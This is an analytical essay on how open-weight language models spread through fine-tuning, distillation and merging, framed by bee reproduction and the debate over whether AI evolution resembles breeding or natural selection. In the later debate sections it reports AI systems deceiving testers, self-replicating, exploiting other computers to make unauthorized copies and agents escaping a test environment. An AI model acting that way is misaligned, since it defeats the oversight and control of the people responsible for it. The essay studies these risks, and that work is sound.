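Godfrey-Smith cares about the germ line because it limits evolution among an organism's parts. A mutation in a liver cell may help that cell multiply, but the cell's line dies with the animal. Worker policing has a comparable effect on genes that make workers lay eggs. Publishing a model's weights removes this limit. A change that an outsider makes to one copy of gpt-oss-20b can pass to any number of later models, so variants within the lineage can compete.

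The low score for integration also matters because members with no stake in the lineage as a whole gain nothing from policing one another. A worker bee cannot live long without her colony, but a gpt-oss-20b derivative for legal drafting would work just as well if every other derivative disappeared.

### What the outsiders have at stake

The relatedness argument for worker policing assumes that a worker that destroys an egg shares genes with the males that survive. Two adapter-based versions of gpt-oss-20b may share more than 99% of their weights, but the people who decide which models to copy do not carry those weights themselves. A fine-tuner gains nothing from the success of a stranger's model just because both started from the same file, so no value of k makes the argument apply to fine-tuners policing one another.

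The efficiency explanation applies somewhat better to outsiders. A worker bee that lays eggs stops gathering food, which harms the whole colony. An outsider who fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b with 18 minutes of rented computing takes no labor away from OpenAI and may make the model more useful. Outsiders could still harm one another if a few dangerous derivatives led developers to stop publishing weights. They would then have a common reason to restrain the worst fine-tuners, but anyone who tried would do all the work and get only a small part of the benefit. Worker bees face the same problem, but the others who benefit are their relatives.

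Outsiders also never belonged to the colony. The closer insect parallel is the foreign worker, such as the *Apis cerana* worker that enters an unrelated colony and lays eggs there, using the hosts' nest and labor. But her offspring take food and space from the hosts, while a fine-tuned copy doesn't interfere with OpenAI's own copies.

### Sons and clones

A worker's son inherits, on average, half of his genes from the queen and half from the drone that fathered the worker. An adapter keeps all of the base model's weights and adds a small correction, so most fine-tunes are much closer to their parent than a worker's son is to the queen. But the number of changed weights is only a rough guide to behavior. For example, training gpt-oss to stop refusing requests would greatly change how it behaves while barely changing the file.

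A worker honeybee's son needs a queen to have descendants. A fine-tune with published weights needs only another person with a computer, so even an 18-minute fine-tune resembles the daughter of a Cape honeybee worker, who can lay female eggs without mating. In this respect, a derivative made through a fine-tuning service is closest to a worker's son. An outsider wanted it, but it can have descendants only if the provider cooperates.

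Continued large-scale training looks at first like a better match for the Cape bee's clone. An outsider trains published weights on a very large amount of new data, and others may adopt the resulting model as a base. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used on gpt-oss-20b would cost about $42,000. The outsider would then have a model that competes with the original and no longer depends on OpenAI's next release.

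But the Cape clone resembles this case only in its independence. She is a near-copy of her mother, while continued training makes a model less and less like its parent. Her line also spread by killing host colonies, whereas a rival model can take users from OpenAI but cannot stop the company from training another model. Both cases involve the loss of a limit that had kept the original reproducer in control, since the worker bees gained the ability to produce females and outsiders gain a starting model that they could not have paid to train themselves.

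### Fine-tuners as breeders

If outsiders are not much like workers, they may be more like the people who bred dogs and wheat. This comparison comes from a debate about natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy meet Lewontin's conditions, and that selection will therefore favor selfish and power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet the conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. Dogs meet them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive animals or kept them from breeding.

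Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if humans decide which individuals have offspring, and it goes feral when it regains that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by the same test, since people decide which to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with altered copies of itself.

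Following Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich also treat the comparison with natural selection as a matter of degree. Evolution in nature mostly happens through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow from one another's systems, and Boudry and Friederich expect features to pass especially freely between open-source models. They argue that natural selection applies less well as lineages become tangled.

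This part of their argument is weak. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich note, and still evolve quickly. A trait that can move between lineages by merging or distillation may spread faster than one that passes only from parent to offspring.

Unlike bees, models also inherit what earlier models learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes Darwinian evolution in AI as selection among existing variants, and Lamarckian evolution as the inheritance of learned improvements by later models. Fine-tuning is Lamarckian in this sense. A worker bee that learns where clover grows cannot pass that knowledge on through an egg, but whatever gpt-oss-20b learns in fine-tuning goes to every model made from the result. This helps the breeder, who can teach a trait directly instead of waiting for it to appear, but later models also inherit whatever the breeder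 taught by mistake.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems for killing, as some people have bred fighting dogs. They argue only that the outcome depends on what the selectors want. Their encouraging examples come from aviation and nuclear power, where safety improved alongside competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Someone who uploads a 16 MB adapter under a pseudonym faces little of that pressure, so the examples are more reassuring about companies like OpenAI than about outsiders.

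### Husbandry or ecology

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios in an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control. One of their examples of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Both parasites and parasites of parasites evolved there.

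They think current AI development is moving toward the ecosystem scenario, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests whether the new version is useful. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that the tests are benchmarks chosen by people, mainly one for fixing software bugs and one of coding challenges. An agent that does badly on them has fewer descendants, and it can't reproduce anywhere else. He is right about this case, because humans set the standard for which variants survive, even though the variation is automatic.

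Open weights are a stronger example for Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They write that copying and altering such models takes few resources and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones spread, so the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that many selectors with different tastes are still selectors. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central program, often without intending to create a breed. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

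His answer defeats the idea that decentralization alone turns breeding into natural selection. But the earlier paper with Friederich gives a reason to doubt that having many human selectors is enough to make the process breeding. The two philosophers accept that people often copy songs, rituals and beliefs from one another without much thought. They call such evolution relatively blind and say it can spread habits that harm the people who copy them, such as addictions. So selection can be blind even when a human makes every copy, depending on how much the person examines before copying. Someone who takes the most-downloaded adapter without testing it is more like a person who picks up a catchy tune than a plant breeder.

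The point about varied tastes is also only partly right. Selectors disagree about whether a model should write fiction or check contracts, so lineages should diverge on those traits. But nearly everyone who wants to alter a model prefers one that fits on an affordable machine, so small models have an advantage whatever the purpose. Small size is harmless in itself, but being slightly more persuasive about its own merits would also help a model in every market, and few people would have asked for that trait.

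Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that later stages of selection can undo earlier ones. A developer may select for docility, and then platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive skill. Boudry accepts this description but replies that humans are breeding these models for traits they value, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. He says that calling the models "selfish" adds nothing when a person planned the result. This seems correct for attackers, since a criminal who trains a model to write malware gets what he wanted.

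Selection for engagement is harder to classify. A platform may keep whichever version holds users longest without knowing why it does, and the reason may be flattery or a habit of ending each answer with a hook. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection, as do Boudry and Friederich. Neither side says how much of the selection among derivatives is unconscious, and knowing this would do more to settle the dispute than choosing between the words "husbandry" and "ecology".

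### Whether breeding for intelligence erodes control

The main objection to comparing AI development with domestication is that people select for different traits in each. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal and plant breeders selected for traits that do not affect human control over reproduction, such as milk yield, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

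The contrast is overstated. People did breed animals for traits that affect control, especially tameness, and the same announcement acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. Animal breeding is therefore evidence that selection can strengthen control when breeders want it to, but not evidence about intelligence, because no breeder has produced an animal that reasons better than its owner.

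Boudry cites chess programs as evidence that software can improve without becoming harder to control. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves. It cannot write to the people who run it or start other software, so it could not escape control however well it played. The example shows that skill alone does not create a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about a system that can write code and use other computers.

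Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more useful. They accept that such a system, if it already had selfish aims, could work out what its selectors were looking for and hide those aims. They reject this as an argument for natural selection because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That reply is logically sound, but it doesn't reduce the practical danger, because a selfish aim might come from another source, such as a flaw in training.

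Boudry's remaining evidence is that newer models score better on alignment tests, a trend he takes from the writer Will Rinehart. If the trend is real, developers have so far improved capability and controllability together. But a test measures only the behavior the tester can see, and this limitation became the first topic of the published exchange.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to *PNAS*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, or phenotype, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing about genes.

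The breeding precedent does not remove the problem, because testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of a million. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, yet the model would fail about 100 times over 100 million conversations with users. The tester would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of catching one failure. Traditional breeding had the same weakness, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But a bad potato variety spreads only as fast as people plant it, while a bad model reaches all its users at once. Müller and colleagues are right about this, although the point applies to any complicated product and does not depend on evolution.

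Müller and colleagues write that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives AI systems leverage over people that could help them acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry denies that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from the deception because the genes for those wings leave more copies. A language model only continues a text in which deception would be natural, and its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

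That last claim conflicts with Boudry's earlier essay, in which he says that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining the model and selecting against the behavior in later releases. If they do, a variant that successfully misleads its testers spreads more than one that gets caught. The selection loop that he says is missing exists where a developer or a downloader chooses which version to keep.

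This mechanism could work, but the exchange offers no evidence that it has, and it may still be too weak to matter. He and Friederich argue that a truly Darwinian route would need deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and Müller and colleagues do not show that this is happening.

Müller and colleagues also say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. They state this in one sentence without supporting data, and Boudry does not respond to it.

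Their most concrete new evidence is two experiments on self-copying. In a 2025 experiment, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and in a 2026 one, models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They concede that neither result came from evolution but argue that both open a path to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry does not discuss the experiments, but he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and in his first essay he called it plausible that some systems will one day go feral. The two sides differ here more about timing than about principle.

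The experiments demonstrate self-copying, which is one requirement of natural selection. The copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves exactly. A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay mentioned OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. This counts against Boudry's remark that AI systems wait until someone asks them for something, but the reader describes copies of existing models, not altered models that passed on their alterations.

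The exchange includes two other disputes that do not bear on whether outsiders are breeders. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people forgo, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. They also disagree about whether AI is near a "Wuhan moment". Müller and colleagues say they meant the comparison as a warning about known and preventable routes to disaster, and Boudry replies that nobody had mapped all the routes to a pandemic in advance.

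### Evidence that would separate many breeders from natural selection

Lewontin's three conditions cannot settle the question, because dog breeding and wild evolution both satisfy them. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), another letter to *PNAS*, proposes a more detailed check of whether an AI system can "become a lineage". Rana and Singh would ask whether the system can create new instances by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or weights persist and are passed on, whether something generates variation, whether rewards or market success select among the variants, and whether the system can act on the outside world.

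Ordinary open-weight models already pass most of this test. An adapter for gpt-oss-20b persists, fine-tuning and merging create variation, downloads select among the results, and many users connect their models to web browsers and other software. They usually differ from a wild population in that a person starts each round of copying, so the most direct evidence would be a record of what triggered each copy. If people started nearly all of the copies, the population would be domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. If models started a growing share themselves, it would be going feral. Rana and Singh already see part of this change within single systems, when an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

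A record of that kind would still not show whether the people were choosing. For that, researchers would need to follow a trait that users do not look for. Suppose that some derivatives recommend other models from their own lineage whenever a user asks for advice, and that people copy them slightly more often as a result. Let p₀ be the share of such models at the start and s their advantage in each round of copying. After t rounds the share p satisfies

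p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × (1 + s)^t

If 1% of models start with a trait and are copied 20% more often than the others in each round, 28% have it after 20 rounds. People made every copy, but perhaps none of them wanted the trait. An experiment could test this by telling half of the people who download models about the trait. If informed users still preferred the models with it, they would be breeding for it. If the advantage vanished among them, the trait had been spreading because users didn't know about it, which is close to what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. If the advantage persisted even among people who disliked the trait, that would be stronger evidence for their concern, since something other than users' preferences would be driving the copying.

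Boudry's claim about varied tastes gives a further test. If breeders select for different traits, derivatives made for law, coding and companionship should grow less alike over time, including in traits such as honesty or a tendency to flatter. If they all move the same way in a trait that none of their makers requested, the cause could be a common selection pressure, shared ancestry or distillation from the same teacher. Turtel describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which one model's fondness for owls passed to another through training data that consisted only of numbers. To attribute the convergence to selection, researchers would first have to compare derivatives of unrelated base models trained on separate data.

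## Documented cases of outsiders training models onward, and the control developers kept

An outsider can train a model onward by altering published weights, by paying for a fine-tuning service, or by training another model on the first one's answers. Companies have used all three methods for commercial products. The table compares how much control the original developer keeps under each. Fine-tuning services have two rows because some work on closed models and others on models whose weights anyone can download.

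| Route | Who holds the new weights | Who picks the training data | Who sees the result | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering open weights | The outsider | The outsider | The outsider, and the developer only if the outsider publishes or sells it | The outsider, until others have copied it |
| Service on a closed model | The provider | The customer, within the provider's rules | Both | The provider or the customer |
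| Service on an open model | The provider, and a customer who downloads them | The customer, within the provider's rules | Both | The provider, but only on its own servers |
| Distilling a closed model | The distiller | The distiller writes the questions, and the developer's model supplies the answers | The distiller, while the developer sees only the questions and answers | The distiller, while the developer can only close accounts |

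### Llama and gpt-oss

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone leaked them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. In March a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make, and neither Meta nor OpenAI had any say in it. The group soon took its public demonstration offline, but by then other people were using the same method.

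Meta began publishing weights for anyone to download with Llama 2 in July 2023. In January 2025 a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, released versions of Llama that it had trained on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Meta has since become more selective about releasing weights. It replaced Llama 4 in April 2026 with Muse Spark, whose weights it keeps private, and in August it released a separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer.

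The change keeps outsiders from altering Muse Spark but does not affect the Llama models they already have. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, listed 15 models that customers could fine-tune in summer 2026, seven of them versions of Llama 3. If Meta trains no more Llama models, any further improvements to them will come from outsiders.

Developers have a financial reason to keep their best models closed. Open models account for 20% of AI use measured in tokens but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Closed models therefore earn about six times as much per token. These figures don't show that revenue was Meta's reason.

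An open model can remain available after a cloud company stops hosting it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* set October 21, 2026 as the date Google would stop hosting 16 open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3. Customers who rely on Google's copy of gpt-oss-20b have to move, but they can download the same file and run it elsewhere, along with any adapter they have made for it.

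### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

Outsiders usually change much less of a model than its developer trained. The best-documented commercial exception is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, the US maker of an AI-assisted code editor. Cursor announced it on March 19, 2026 without naming a base model. Two days later, a developer known as Fynn posted an internal identifier from Cursor's server responses. It referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

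Both companies then confirmed the link. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the announcement should have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot said through its Kimi account that Cursor had permission under a commercial partnership arranged by the hosting company Fireworks AI. Kimi's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently, and Cursor was earning roughly eight times that amount.

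The companies agree that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but the size of Kimi's contribution is less certain. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson says the base model accounts for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the same statement as a quarter of the "pretraining", the first and usually largest stage of training.

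The first version is more plausible because it fits what is known about the next model, Composer 2.5. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that this model, released in May, starts from the same Kimi weights and that Cursor's own later-stage training made up 85% of the computing. If both percentages are right, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

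The amount of computing spent on further training doesn't show how much a model inherited from its base. Most of Composer's general knowledge may still come from Kimi, since Cursor concentrated on coding. That training does seem to have helped. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 44.2 for the previous Composer and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the scores suggest that an outsider starting from an open model could come close to the closed models of the time in one field.

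Cursor built a business partly on another company's weights, but it may not remain an outsider. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch on hardware belonging to SpaceX, which in April 2026 obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

### Fine-tuning services at OpenAI

OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service to customers in August 2023, starting with GPT-3.5, and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. Because OpenAI holds the weights of these models, it can shut them all down.

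OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a discussion on the company's forum, a customer writes that only GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, were still open to fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, and those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with their base models. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, so a model trained in the last few days could be used for little more than a week.

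OpenAI suggests a newer, unmodified replacement in each case, such as GPT-5.4 nano for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. Customers keep their training examples but lose what the model learned from them. One customer asked on the forum whether the money and computing would be wasted. That depends on whether a newer model can do the same task from a written prompt.

Outsiders can still fine-tune gpt-oss after the closure, but OpenAI cannot inspect the data they use, as it could on its own service.

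### Fine-tuning services at Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines

Google still sells fine-tuning of its closed Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, and chooses the size of the adapter and the number of passes through the data. Google trains the model and gives the customer an address on its servers for sending requests, rather than the weights.

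In summer 2026 Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning available in preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In September it added a preview of reinforcement learning to its web console, which lets customers write a rule that scores the model's answers instead of supplying example answers. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between July and early September, but did not announce supervised fine-tuning for them in its notes for those months.

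A tuned Gemini model lasts about as long as its base model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a retirement date of May 19, 2027 or later, at least a year after release. Rules that Google Cloud published by March 2026 block new tuning of a model one month before retirement, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a post on Google's forum, Cristobal reported that a tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash was due to expire on the same day as the base model, and asked whether customers would have to pay for tuning again each time a base model was retired. Google later postponed the base model's retirement by about four months.

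Google has also let fine-tuning lapse once before. Customers of the Gemini API, a separate service for software developers, lost it in May 2025 when Google deprecated the last model there that supported it. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* directed them to the cloud service and said the company planned to restore the feature.

Amazon offers fine-tuning on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. In summer 2026, the list of models that customers could fine-tune had seven Llama models, seven of Amazon's own and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that Amazon scheduled one of its seven, the image generator Nova Canvas, for retirement in September 2026.

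According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers get either six months' or 45 days' notice before a model launched since September 7, 2026 is retired. During the notice period, they can't start new fine-tuning jobs but can keep using models they have already tuned, although they may lose access after 15 idle days. After retirement, requests to the base model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement, and Amazon advises customers to move their tuned versions beforehand. Older models stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

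When Amazon retires a Llama model, customers who fine-tuned it can repeat the training on downloaded weights, but this is not possible with Claude 3 Haiku because Anthropic has never published its weights.

The closed language models on these lists are small, old or both, and Anthropic's only entry is more than two years old. None of the three companies lets ordinary customers fine-tune its strongest current model, though private agreements may allow it.

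Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has made fine-tuning its main business. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that the company opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to all customers in December 2025. In July 2026 it released the first model of its own, Inkling, which can be downloaded or fine-tuned on Tinker. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company acknowledging that Inkling is not the strongest model available, but a good one to customize.

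Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines cannot disable its customers' models by closing its service, because a customer who has downloaded an adapter from Tinker can attach it to the public Inkling weights on any suitable machine. The company does see the training data and results while customers use Tinker.

### Anthropic's accusation of distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its model Claude to train their own models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of the same practice earlier that month in a memo to US lawmakers.

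Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, low enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly sent their requests through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

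The prompts Anthropic describes show that a distiller can choose what to take from a model. In some, the distiller asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model worked steps to imitate. In others, the distiller asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. The distiller can use these grades to reward its own model during training, so the student learns Claude's standards without copying its wording. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to teach a behavior that Anthropic had not chosen.

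Anthropic could see this happening but had little power over the result. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Closing accounts did not stop the resellers, who replaced each banned account with another. Blocking all access would not remove what a student model had already learned.

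How much the accused companies gained is uncertain. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges would supply 16 billion tokens, at most a percent or two of the trillions that OpenAI used in the first stage of training gpt-oss. That is too little to replace the first stage, but it could provide a large part of the data for the second, which teaches the kinds of skill that Anthropic says the companies targeted.

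Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post does not include the underlying records, so readers can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its request counts are probably reliable because they come from its own servers. But they don't establish its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, since Anthropic cannot see what else went into its rivals' training.

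Anthropic also warns in the post that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, because someone distilling Claude for its coding skill has no reason to collect refusals, but Anthropic reports no test of the resulting models.

### Descendants that nobody disclosed

Distillation can also happen openly. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker customers now fine-tune Inkling. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, trained on Claude's answers, but does not say which Kimi model its accusation concerns. If it was K2.5, some of Claude's habits may have reached a Tinker customer through two other companies, and a diagram of who copied whose weights would show no connection between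 Claude and that customer's model.

These links became public in different ways. Thinking Machines reported its use of Kimi, Cursor's servers included a revealing name in their responses, and Anthropic had logs of the requests. Many descendants would leave no such trace. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5, runs it on rented chips and trains another model on a million of its answers sends nothing to Moonshot. If someone fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b at home and never shares the result, the only record on Hugging Face is a download, which looks the same as one by someone who only wants to run the model.

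The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total. One exposed product would imply about nine hidden ones if one in ten commercial products with an undisclosed base model were exposed, and about 99 if one in a hundred were. Cursor's case does not show which rate is closer to the truth. Many of its users were programmers who could inspect the server's responses, so it was probably more likely to be exposed than, say, a customer-service chatbot.

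The known cases are also a poor guide to hidden descendants. A law firm that trains gpt-oss-20b on its own contracts has good reason to keep the model private, and so does a criminal who trains it to write convincing scam messages. Neither model would appear in the public record, but only the criminal's would worsen the alignment of the model population.

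## Counts of who trains base models and who modifies them

Nobody can count the modified models that people keep private, but Hugging Face records the ones published there. In 2025 the site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026). Researchers have used these records to estimate how few organisations train base models and how many modified models others make from them.

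### Organisations that train open models

The closest thing to a list of open-model developers is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and sorts the 24 organisations behind them by region. Thirteen are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, nine are American, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and two are European, Mistral and Hugging Face.

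The list leaves out companies that publish no weights, such as Anthropic, and five South Korean companies that, according to Hugging Face, their government chose in 2025 to build competitive national models. Some of the 1,500 models are not base models, including a popular one that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1. But even a list three times as long would have fewer than 100 names, while Hugging Face has 13 million users.

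A few of the 24 organisations receive most of the downloads. By March 2026 people had downloaded the tracked models 2.04 billion times. Qwen models accounted for 46% of those downloads and Meta's Llama models for 23%. A new developer can still catch up quickly. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and by May 2026 it had 68.3 million downloads, nearly twice as many as any other model with 10 to 50 billion weights.

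### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company can keep its own weights private, but by that estimate outsiders can alter an open model of similar ability about four months later.

However, few outsiders can run the most capable open models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at eight bits each, about 50 times as much as the gpt-oss-20b file. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Developers are building larger models faster than most users can adopt them, and the study estimates that the delay may exceed a year. A four-month delay is a reasonable estimate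 for a company like Cursor, which can rent thousands of chips. A hobbyist with one chip has to wait longer for an equally capable model that fits on it.

### Family trees of 1.86 million models

The most detailed study of descent among published models is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025). They collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time. This metadata lists each model's maker, task, licence, languages, downloads and other details. If a model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge of another, a tag in its metadata can name the parent. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees.

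IBM's Granite 3.1 had a family tree of 147 models on Hugging Face. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Quantizations and adapters rarely have descendants elsewhere on the site either, so Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tunes to study inheritance over several generations.

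They counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. Each child in these trees has one parent, so about a tenth of the models on the site were fine-tunes with a recorded parent. There were 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four, so about 21% of the fine-tunes had a recorded grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent. The longest chains reached nearly 40 generations.

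Most recorded fine-tunes are thus one step from the top of their tree. Some of the deeper ones include a step by the original developer, which may publish a raw model and then a version trained to follow instructions. An outsider's fine-tune of the second version is a third generation, although the outsider took only one of the two steps. The 21% is therefore an upper estimate of how often outsiders build on other outsiders' recorded fine-tunes.

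### Siblings more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues then asked whether related models resemble one another. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common term, such as a language or a licence. The number is larger if the term appears more often in that record and if it is rarer across the whole site. If v and w are the lists for two models, their similarity is

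(v · w)/(|v| |w|)

This is 1 when the two records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share no terms.

Models from the same family were more similar than models paired at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more similar to each other than either was to the parent, which is the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If each child randomly changed a tenth of its parent's traits, parent and child would share 90% of their traits, but two siblings would share only about 81%, because each would have its own changes.

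Sibling models can be closer to each other than to their parent only if their makers tend to change the same things. Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives usually list one or a few, most often English. If two people independently fine-tune the same multilingual model and both tag the result "English", the siblings match each other on language but not the parent. Tasks also change in a consistent direction. Parent and child listed different tasks in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

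Honeybee sisters can also be more closely related to each other than to their mother. If the queen has mated once, relatedness is 3/4 between sisters and 1/2 between mother and daughter. The sisters are closer because they share their father's genes. Among fine-tunes, the shared influence is the habits and software of the people who make them.

A model's maker or the maker's software writes its metadata, so Laufer and colleagues' comparison of metadata to DNA can mislead. The metadata can change while the model's behavior stays the same. Tagging a fine-tune "English", for example, does not remove its ability to use Spanish. Models with nearly identical metadata can also behave very differently. One adapter for gpt-oss-20b might make it reason in German and another might make it comply with dangerous requests, yet their metadata could differ in little more than the language tag.

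The researchers repeated the comparison with two other similarity measures and with the longer descriptions that makers write for their models, and the general pattern held. All of these tests compare text about models, so finding out whether siblings also behave alike would require experiments on the models themselves.

### Changes of licence

Licences are the metadata most directly relevant to developers' control, because they state what the developer allows people to do with a model and its descendants. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 cases and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000.

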